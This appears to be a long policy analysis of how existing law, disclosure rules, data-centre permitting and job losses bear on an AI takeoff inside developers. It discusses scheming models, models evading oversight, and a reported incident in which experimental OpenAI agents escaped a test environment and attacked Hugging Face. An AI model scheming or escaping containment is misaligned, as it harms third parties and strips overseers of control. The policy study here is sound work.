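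Stix and colleagues focused on two dangers. A company might unknowingly use an AI system that was *scheming* (covertly pursuing its own goals) to build later systems, and lose control of them. A company might also use rapid internal progress to gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

Their legal review of more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU texts was less bleak. They found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. This suggests that governments could have begun some oversight by interpreting existing laws.

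Regulation of other dangerous products begins before they go on sale. Stix and colleagues compared AI with biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators require risk assessments and limit who may handle a substance inside the organisation. They recommended similar steps to AI companies: testing systems for scheming before internal use, restricting access, setting up an oversight board, sharing safety information with government agencies and planning jointly for emergencies. They also suggested that governments might offer the companies energy or better security in return for information.

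### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every quarter.

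New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly identical duties from January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to register and renew every two years, and it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

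The California and New York laws both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could let a model do much of its research for months and claim to be still testing it.

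SB 53 also does not set a level of risk at which internal use must stop. Each company writes its own limits, and the state can fine it for breaking them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every 16 minutes during the first half of 2026.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers in-house systems

The European Union's AI Act does not make clear whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls the question open but sets out a strong case for coverage. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the Union, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. A developer that gave an unreleased research agent to staff in its Paris office would seem to be covered. It might also be covered if the agent ran in California and staff in Paris used the results.

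The law is less clear for the general-purpose models that such agents run on. The Act's rules for these models apply when a company places them "on the market", which does not seem to describe internal use. Pistillo responds by citing one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its beginning, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that does research needs access to code, tools and chips, so in practice the developer will nearly always have built it into a system.

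However, the same recital excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might claim this exclusion for a model used as an AI researcher, but the claim would be weak if its main use was building the next commercial model.

The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To define "scientific", Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments that use less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to be deceptive so they can study deception would be exempt, while an agent that makes training runs more efficient would not. The comparison has limits, because a scientific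 project can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and a general discovery that an AI system makes about learning might later become the basis of a product.

Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes into service. It applies to building a model, but not necessarily to using that model to build its successor.

Kwon and Casper also think the Act probably covers most internal deployment, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their view is not independent support. Each of Pistillo's arguments depends on a link to Europe, so an American developer might avoid the Act for a while by keeping both the system and its results away from its European staff.

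### Systems that change and regulators who cannot see them

Clearer wording would not solve two other problems that Kwon and Casper identify. One is that regulators assess AI at particular moments, while internal systems change constantly. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to report, it need not disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. If software efficiency doubled every month during a takeoff, it would rise eightfold between summaries.

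The other problem is that regulators know only what the company tells them. A public product leaves evidence such as complaints, independent tests and press coverage, but an internal one may leave none. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deployment by noncompliant companies would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years undetected, unless an employee spoke up.

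Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not what systems those companies have. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. As of January 2026, the RAISE Act had no equivalent protection.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, for general-purpose models |
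| Regular information on purely internal models | Confidential quarterly summary | Confidential quarterly summary | High-level description of safety processes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who judges whether a change to a model matters | The developer | The developer | The developer |

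Regulators in other fields see much more than AI regulators do. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

### What developers might have to disclose

The state laws require summaries but do not specify their contents in detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list covering the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The list would apply to any model that helps build or maintain a developer's AI, including models the public can use, so a company could not avoid disclosure by releasing a model.

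They give priority to four disclosures, which they think would burden companies least:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it would do about them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The figure for human review is the most relevant to a takeoff, because a sharp fall in it would suggest that AI was taking over the work of improving itself. Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly.

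Charnock and colleagues also discuss several objections to disclosure. Details of how a company divides its compute could reveal its research strategy, and rivals who saw it moving chips to internal research might hurry to do the same. A description of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Companies that had to publish embarrassing findings might stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues answer most of these objections by proposing that companies publish short summaries and give the details in confidence to regulators or outside evaluators. They do not estimate how much staff time and computing this would take, but they expect most of it to go into setting up the system.

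Their answer to dishonest reports is weaker. They argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This deterrent works only if someone can compare the record with the facts. Charnock and colleagues note that METR has examined internal models at four companies. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can still keep the evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's later assessment.

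Kwon and Casper describe stronger measures. Legislators could make duties depend on what a system does, such as whether it does work that the company relies on, or on how much compute the company uses to run it. What a system does is closer to the risk, but compute is easier to check. Regulators could require continuous logs, and penalties could scale with revenue or apply to executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems can do. These rules would apply to only a handful of companies, so legislators could constrain a takeoff inside them without changing institutions across the economy.

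Some developers would probably fight such rules in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train publicly available AI. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj explains that xAI also called the requirement forced speech, and that developers could raise the same constitutional arguments against later transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing. Confidential reports to a regulator should be easier to defend than public ones, because they would not reveal trade secrets to the public.

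### General law and the OpenAI lawsuit

Older laws that don't mention AI can still apply to internal deployment. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later.

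California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), used the state's existing powers to demand information. He sued on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision that dates from 1872.

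SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the attack itself. The version Newsom signed defines critical safety incidents to include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nobody reported injuries at Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so the state doesn't need to fit the attack into one of SB 53's categories.

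The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. The state argues that this endangered everyone who depends on internet-connected computers. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

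In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who argued that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The fines could be small. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. But the state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices and to order the company to end them. Such an order could dictate how OpenAI tests its models, which no California AI statute currently does.

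Four advocacy groups had gone further four days earlier. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). As private plaintiffs, they must also show that they lost money or property, which the law has required since 2004.

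Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is more conventional because it concerns ChatGPT, a product already on sale. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. California's case is a better test of the fourth premise because the conduct happened during a company's own research.

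The California case also shows where general law is weak. The state learned of the problem because the agents attacked another company. If AI systems improved rapidly without hurting anyone outside the company, there would be no victim to complain, and a claim based only on possible danger would be harder to prove. Claims of deception depend on the company having made promises, so a company that promised less would be safer from them. SB 53 helps because it requires developers to publish their safety commitments, which prosecutors can then hold them to.

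No court has yet ruled on the state's claims, but Bonta needed no new law to bring them. The suit is therefore an example of institutions acting without having to change. It also shows that a developer can be free to start a project and still face legal claims over how it runs the project.

Having no enabling law can even leave a developer more exposed to liability. In the 1860s, English courts held that a railway whose Act authorised steam locomotives was liable for fires from their sparks only if it had been careless. A railway without that authority was liable even if it had taken care. AI developers don't need an Act to train their models, so they lack this protection when the models do damage.

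## Energy, land and chip supply

Under existing law, a developer can train a model without anyone's permission, but its chips need land and electricity, and the people who control these can refuse to supply them. If enough of them refused soon enough, the fifth premise, about outside cooperation, would fail.

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres' annual electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. The increase equals the output of 53 one-gigawatt power stations running continuously. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a slightly higher IEA projection from November, of roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030.

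The world can probably supply the 3% of its electricity that data centres would use, but particular grids may struggle. In Britain, the 140 data centres that developers have proposed could together need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build all of them, but the grid company has to plan without knowing which ones they will drop.

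### From a site to a working data centre

A large American data centre needs agreement from several outsiders, most of whom decide separately.

| Step | Who has to agree | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Landowner, city or county council, sometimes voters | Months to years |
| Grid connection | Local utility, often a regional grid operator | Often longer than the one to two years of construction |
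| On-site power, if the grid is too slow | Air-pollution regulator, gas pipeline company, turbine maker | Depends on a growing backlog of turbine orders |
| Water | Water utility, or a state agency for wells | Usually alongside zoning |
| Tax agreement | City or county, state legislature | Months, and a public vote can add more |
| Chips | Chip designers, chip factories and memory makers | Memory will be short until at least the end of 2027 |

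Land is usually easier to find than energy or chips. Developers can choose among many plots for a data centre, so no single owner can hold out for an exorbitant price the way owners along a canal route could. Developers are also fitting more computing into less space. The IEA expects that by 2027 one rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households.

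Electricity tends to take longer. The developer applies to the local utility, whose engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load and what upgrades it would require. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) describes long connection queues that have made electricity "a binding constraint" in some areas. Developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first, so the queues overstate immediate demand.

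New high-voltage lines commonly take four to eight years to build in rich countries. They are the closest modern equivalent of a railway because they cross many owners' land, which utilities often acquire through eminent domain. A takeoff that depended on such a line would not count as strictly contained under the definition used here, although it would need no new law.

Water needs depend on the cooling system. A data centre that cools by evaporation may need a large supply from the local utility or a permit to pump groundwater. One that recirculates its coolant needs much less water but usually more electricity, so a developer with plenty of power can often manage with little water. A company can also build without a tax agreement, but it will pay more and may prefer a town that offers better terms.

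The supply of chips depends on a few companies, and towns have no control over it. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, and three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory used with them. The IEA reported in April 2026 that this memory had become scarce over the previous six months and would stay scarce through at least the end of 2027. The memory makers willingly sell everything they produce, and the richest developers can outbid everyone else, but the shortage limits how fast developers as a group can expand.

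### Clarksville, Arkansas

Clarksville, a town of just under 10,000 people in the Arkansas River Valley, went through several of these steps between 2022 and 2026. The Californian company Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data centre there. Local officials and the company laid the groundwork quietly in 2022, and the project then passed its zoning and council votes with little controversy (Platt, 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*).

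Some rules did change. The City of Clarksville passed an ordinance allowing data centres in its industrial districts, which state law let the council do by majority vote. In 2023 the Arkansas legislature had created a sales tax exemption for data centre projects.

Many residents noticed only when construction began. From her mother's hospital room in January 2026, Karen Fawley saw crews clearing a wooded hillside. About a hundred people came to a town hall meeting in July, and residents had submitted more than 80 questions beforehand. Only two of the six council members attended, and they could not answer many of the questions. A "community benefits package" had just disappeared from the council's agenda.

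The council approved two bond ordinances that month, and residents gathered 425 signatures to put each one to a public vote. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports that one ordinance authorised up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and improvements, and the other up to $5 billion for acquiring land. Under both, the city would lease the project to a company and agree on payments in place of taxes. Residents were therefore voting mainly on a tax deal, since in arrangements like this the city usually owns the property on paper, which exempts it from ordinary property tax, and the company's rent repays the bonds.

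The two ceilings add up to more than eight times the announced cost of the project. They are limits rather than spending plans, and the larger one may leave room for replacing equipment, since AI chips go out of date within a few years. The ceilings also show that land is a small part of the cost of a data centre. The town controls the land, but most of the money would go to companies elsewhere that make the equipment.

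*Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that voters approved the bonds on December 1. A defeat would not have cancelled the data centre, because the measures were not a direct vote on whether Serverfarm could build it, as McCauley points out, and the company had already been building for most of a year. Serverfarm would still have lost this financing and tax agreement, and might have had to renegotiate, find other money or build less.

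Clarksville had more reason to agree than richer towns do. Baldor Electric and HanesBrands had both closed factories in the area, and one council member told Platt that young people were leaving because there were few good jobs. Residents around Little Rock have opposed two planned data centres much more loudly. But a developer only needs agreement from enough towns with access to power, and some of those will have lost factories too.

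### The 2026 ballot measures

Opponents of data centres won almost everywhere else. McCauley counts 47 ballot measures decided by November 13, of which 46 limited data centres and one favoured them. Adding Clarksville's two votes makes the count 46 out of 49. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that nearly 40 of the measures were on ballots in ten states on November 3. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of them, and 77% of voters sided against development. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

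These results probably overstate how many towns would refuse, because opponents tend to force votes where they expect to win. The measures also differed in strength. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks outright bans, megawatt limits, site-specific rezoning votes, agreements with developers, rules that require voter approval, and advisory questions. Mahoney describes the successful measures as bans or halts to planned projects, which would be too strong for any that were only advisory.

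The industry's one victory on November 3, in Harwood, North Dakota, was also limited. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that a proposal on the ballot would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, has disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres. The result did not affect the multibillion-dollar facility that Applied Digital already had in progress, because the council had rezoned 320 acres for it in September 2025 and the new rules would have covered only later projects.

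A local vote can affect a data centre project most before construction starts. In Mandan, North Dakota, residents will decide on December 15 whether to ban data centres that need 25 megawatts (MW) or more. The developer Stark Power plans to build one there but has not started and still needs the city's approval, so a ban could stop it. Once a company has its permits and has begun work, American law generally protects it from later zoning changes. Some measures would only delay projects. Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium.

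A town cannot block a project in the next county, and the United States has nearly 39,000 county, city and township governments, or more than 800 for each of the 46 restrictive measures. This comparison understates the effect of the votes, because few places have spare power and councils can refuse projects without a ballot. If refusals spread through the areas with the best grid connections, developers would have to pay more or wait longer to build, though they could still use the chips they had already installed.

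### Ways round a refusal

When a town refuses a project, the firm's simplest option is to try another town, but that town may depend on the same congested grid. If so, its consent does not shorten the wait for power.

Developers can avoid some of that wait by generating their own electricity. The IEA's largest example is a data centre in Tennessee that started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them back once it had a 150 MW grid connection. Companies are building about 5.6 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres and developing over 70 GW more, nearly all in the United States. The IEA used satellite images to track sites with a planned capacity of 50 GW, and in February 2026 work had not started on three quarters of that capacity.

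Running a data centre without the grid is expensive. Gas turbines are typically available for 85% to 95% of the year, while data centres aim to run at least 99.999% of the time. A 1 GW data centre would therefore need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. The plant also needs a pipeline and an air permit, and can itself provoke opposition. Mahoney says much of the current resistance began in Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's data centre. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030 and finds that most operators still prefer the grid.

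Nuclear power is slower to bring online. Companies have announced 45 GW of small reactors for data centres, but the first commercial ones should start only around 2030. Even restarting a closed reactor takes time. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy about 835 MW from a unit at Three Mile Island that its owner hopes to have running again in 2027.

Town councils' zoning rules have little force on federal land, so companies can largely avoid them by building there. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres. Companies on these sites still need a lease, an environmental review and electricity, and they depend on the support of whichever administration is in office.

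A higher level of government could also override local refusals by law (pre-emption). Towns get their zoning powers from their states, so a state legislature can take some of them back. Congress did something similar for mobile phones in 1996, when it let local governments influence where masts go but barred them from prohibiting the service. There has been less support for doing this with data centres. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for overriding state AI laws, but he excluded state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A takeoff that depended on a pre-emption law would not have bypassed institutional change, because the law would be a new rule about who decides how land is used.

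A firm that builds data centres abroad has to deal with another country's institutions, and often with the US government as well. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 MW due in 2026, but exporting the chips required American licences. Foreign grids also have queues, and the IEA noted in 2025 that several jurisdictions had paused new data centres while grid operators dealt with a backlog of requests. It has since added that data centres in conflict zones have been attacked.

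Data centres in orbit are still experiments and proposals, though they would have constant sunlight and no neighbours. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia data centre chip in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites. A company running data centres in orbit needs launch licences and radio frequencies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires its government to authorise and supervise its activities. It would also need chips from the same factories that supply data centres on the ground.

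### Existing chips and new ones

Nearly all of these refusals affect new capacity. Chips that are already running have a building, a power supply and permits. Interrupting them would mean cutting off an existing customer, a much bigger step than turning down an application. A takeoff driven only by software would run on existing chips and so need little new land or power.

The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. If capacity kept tripling every 18 months, halting all construction for that long would leave developers with a third of the capacity they would otherwise have. That is a serious loss, but Forethought considers it fairly plausible that software could rapidly become 1,000 times more efficient. At the same rate of construction, matching that gain with new data centres would take more than nine years, leaving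 aside improvements in the chips.

This comparison is much less reassuring for developers if a shortage of compute for experiments limits the pace of research, because zoning disputes and memory shortages would then slow AI research. The disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics is therefore also about how much influence utilities and county councils have over a takeoff.

Selling AI also takes chips, so a developer that cannot expand has to divide its chips between research and paying customers. A shortage would therefore undermine the strong conclusion, about economic output, sooner than the weak one. The largest technology companies are investing as if software alone were not enough. They invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion.

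### The industrial explosion

Large growth in physical output would need far more land and energy than AI research would. Forethought calls the fastest version of this growth an *industrial explosion*. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers so well that physical output could rise perhaps tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the system could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology. In the last stage, tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

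The second stage is a wider version of Forethought's chip production loop, and growth in it no longer depends on the supply of workers. But each time the number of robots doubles, everything else that goes into making them has to double too. A sector that used 3% of the world's electricity, as data centres may in 2030, would need almost the entire present supply after five doublings. At one doubling a year, the world would have to roughly double its electricity supply in about five years.

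Mineral supply could be harder to expand. The IEA found in 2021 that mines had taken more than 16 years on average to get from discovery to first production. AI could speed up exploration, robots could speed up digging, and existing mines can often produce more, but a new mine also needs permits and the agreement of people living nearby. Processing is also concentrated. According to the IEA, China supplies 99% of the world's refined gallium, which is used in electronics that manage power in advanced data centres. It also has about 99% of the capacity to make the most common type of battery for storing electricity at fixed sites. Governments have already restricted trade in some of these materials and components, so an industrial explosion outside China could initially depend on China's consent.

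Permits can greatly slow this kind of growth because the delay recurs with every doubling. Suppose a group of factories can copy itself in a year, but each new generation must first wait two years for approval after the last one is finished. Output then doubles every three years, and over ten years it grows by a factor of about 10 instead of about 1,000. An industrial explosion would hardly be noticeable at first.

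The calculation assumes that officials approve one generation at a time. A company could apply years ahead for all the sites it expected to need, or a government could set aside a vast area and approve everything in it at once. One country with enough empty land, energy and minerals might be enough, even if every town elsewhere refused permission. That country would probably have to rewrite its rules on land, labour and the environment to create such a zone. The rest of the world might change very little until the products arrived.

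### Separate bargains or general reform

The consents that developers need today can look like a long series of private deals. Clarksville's leaders used existing powers to zone a site, negotiate payments and approve bonds, and residents then used theirs to force a vote on the bonds. If the town had refused, Serverfarm could have looked elsewhere, and few people outside Johnson County would have noticed. Deals like this involve institutions without changing them across the economy. Britain's Parliament once reorganised land similarly, one petition at a time, and Bogart and Richardson found that it kept up with demand.

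Developers can also settle many of the objections with money. If neighbours fear higher electricity bills, a developer can offer to pay for the new lines and power stations its data centre needs. The IEA argues that data centres do not have to raise prices, and can even lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because they spread its fixed costs over more sales. Prices are more likely to rise where supply is already tight and regulators let utilities pass the costs on to all customers.

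The best evidence for general reform comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between American states. In December 2025 FERC found that PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had unjust and unreasonable rules for data centres beside power plants. It told PJM to write new ones, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

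Six months later FERC went much further. On June 18, 2026, it issued six orders on connections to the high-voltage grid in response to demand from data centres (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Such orders require an operator to justify its rules or propose changes. According to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*, FERC asked for five categories of reform, gave the operators until August 17 to respond, and left open the possibility of action in other regions.

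These reforms extend beyond AI. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested that a "large load" could be any new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. A steelworks or a chip factory could qualify, so AI developers' demand for power may change the terms on which every large new factory connects to the grid.

Local governments have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the City of Little Rock authorised an agreement for one data centre project. In June 2026 it adopted standards for all such projects, and officials have since drafted a moratorium. British railway law developed similarly. After decades of separate Acts, Parliament collected the standard terms for buying land into one statute in 1845, and later railway Acts could adopt them.

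So far, developers have mostly obtained land through separate deals, while their demand for electricity is leading to general reform. This is because one town's decision about land has little effect on the next town, but everyone on a grid shares the same lines and the same queue to connect. Even the FERC orders fall well short of economy-wide change, since they change the rules of one industry and require nothing of schools, hospitals or most employers.

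Whether the reforms restrict or speed up construction matters as much as how broad they are. The local measures mostly restrict data centres, while FERC wants grid operators to connect them faster without shifting the costs to other customers. The IEA likewise recommends better management of connection queues and quicker permits. Developers tripled the capacity of their most advanced data centres before any of FERC's June reforms could take effect, so they did not need new rules to get this far. An industrial explosion would make new rules much more necessary, because a company that had to double its factories every year could not negotiate separately with every town.

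## Job losses and public consent

A town can refuse to host a data centre, but most people will never get a vote on one. They are more likely to be affected by AI at work. If enough people lost their jobs to AI, workers and voters might stop cooperating or force governments to act against the developers, and the fifth premise would fail.

### The argument from displacement

The argument is that if AI does work that employers now pay people to do, employers will need fewer workers, so employment or wages will fall. Governments will then collect less tax on pay while more people claim benefits. To balance their budgets and keep voters' support, they will have to change benefits, taxes and perhaps the ownership of AI companies. These reforms would reach almost everyone, so a takeoff could not bypass institutional change.

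The US government depends heavily on taxing pay. In 2024, individual income taxes supplied about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about 35% and corporate taxes about a tenth, according to the Congressional Budget Office. If a company replaces an unmarried worker earning $80,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000 a year, and the worker finds no other job, the government loses about $12,000 in payroll taxes and $9,000 in income tax. The company saves about $66,000, including its own share of the payroll tax, and owes up to $14,000 more in corporate tax. That leaves a gap of at least $7,000 a year before the worker claims any benefits. The gap is wider for Social Security and Medicare, because payroll taxes fund them directly and corporate tax does not.

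Governments could respond to small job losses under existing rules, by paying unemployment benefits and changing tax rates in ordinary budgets. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptive policies because the effects on workers will be uneven. Only large and lasting losses would make a new system of benefits or ownership hard to avoid.

The argument also tacitly assumes that job losses come before or during the takeoff. If AI capability took off inside a few data centres and the job losses came two years later, governments might rewrite the whole welfare system, but the takeoff would already have happened without those changes. Even early reforms might not slow the takeoff. A government could pay generous benefits to everyone AI had displaced while developers carried on training models. It could also tax AI profits to fund the benefits, which would give it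 a reason to want those profits to grow.

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett expect visible job losses to shift public opinion before AI has transformative effects. *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), a later Epoch AI essay, gives a reason to expect slower losses. A staff writer gave three of the job's regular tasks to the AI agents of early 2026 and guessed when AI would manage each one. All three guesses fell between late 2027 and early 2029, but the writer expected to keep the job for a handful of years after that. When AI takes over one task, people spend more time on the tasks it still does badly, and it is hard to know in advance what those will be.

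Job losses can also take a long time to change policy. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States at least 2 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The US government did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. Sudden losses would probably get a faster response, as the pandemic did in 2020, but the response to gradual losses might come too late.

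### Employment in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the most detailed American evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. The data show no sign of job losses across the economy.

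Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Since 2022, their employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if employment there had also risen by 10%. This shortfall, which was 15% in July 2025, arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

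Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be small compared with total employment. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall comes to roughly 0.9% of all jobs. Growth in less exposed work offset most of the shortfall, and total employment in the age group fell by about 2%.

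It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Adjustment | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed | Range |
|---|---|---|
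| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate and makes it statistically compatible with zero. Something else may have hurt jobs for graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The best evidence that AI played a part is that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where users mostly work alongside it.

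Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates usually struggle most to find work. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

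*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares college majors instead. It measures each major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to take, then follows later graduates through employment and earnings records. In the Census Bureau's September version, graduates of the most exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earned 13% less, partly because they had moved into lower-paying industries. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, so AI could be making careers worse without raising unemployment much. Economists still disagree about what is causing the weak job market for graduates. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concludes that AI has reduced demand for some positions. The Economic Policy Institute's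 *Class of 2026* finds that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weakness.

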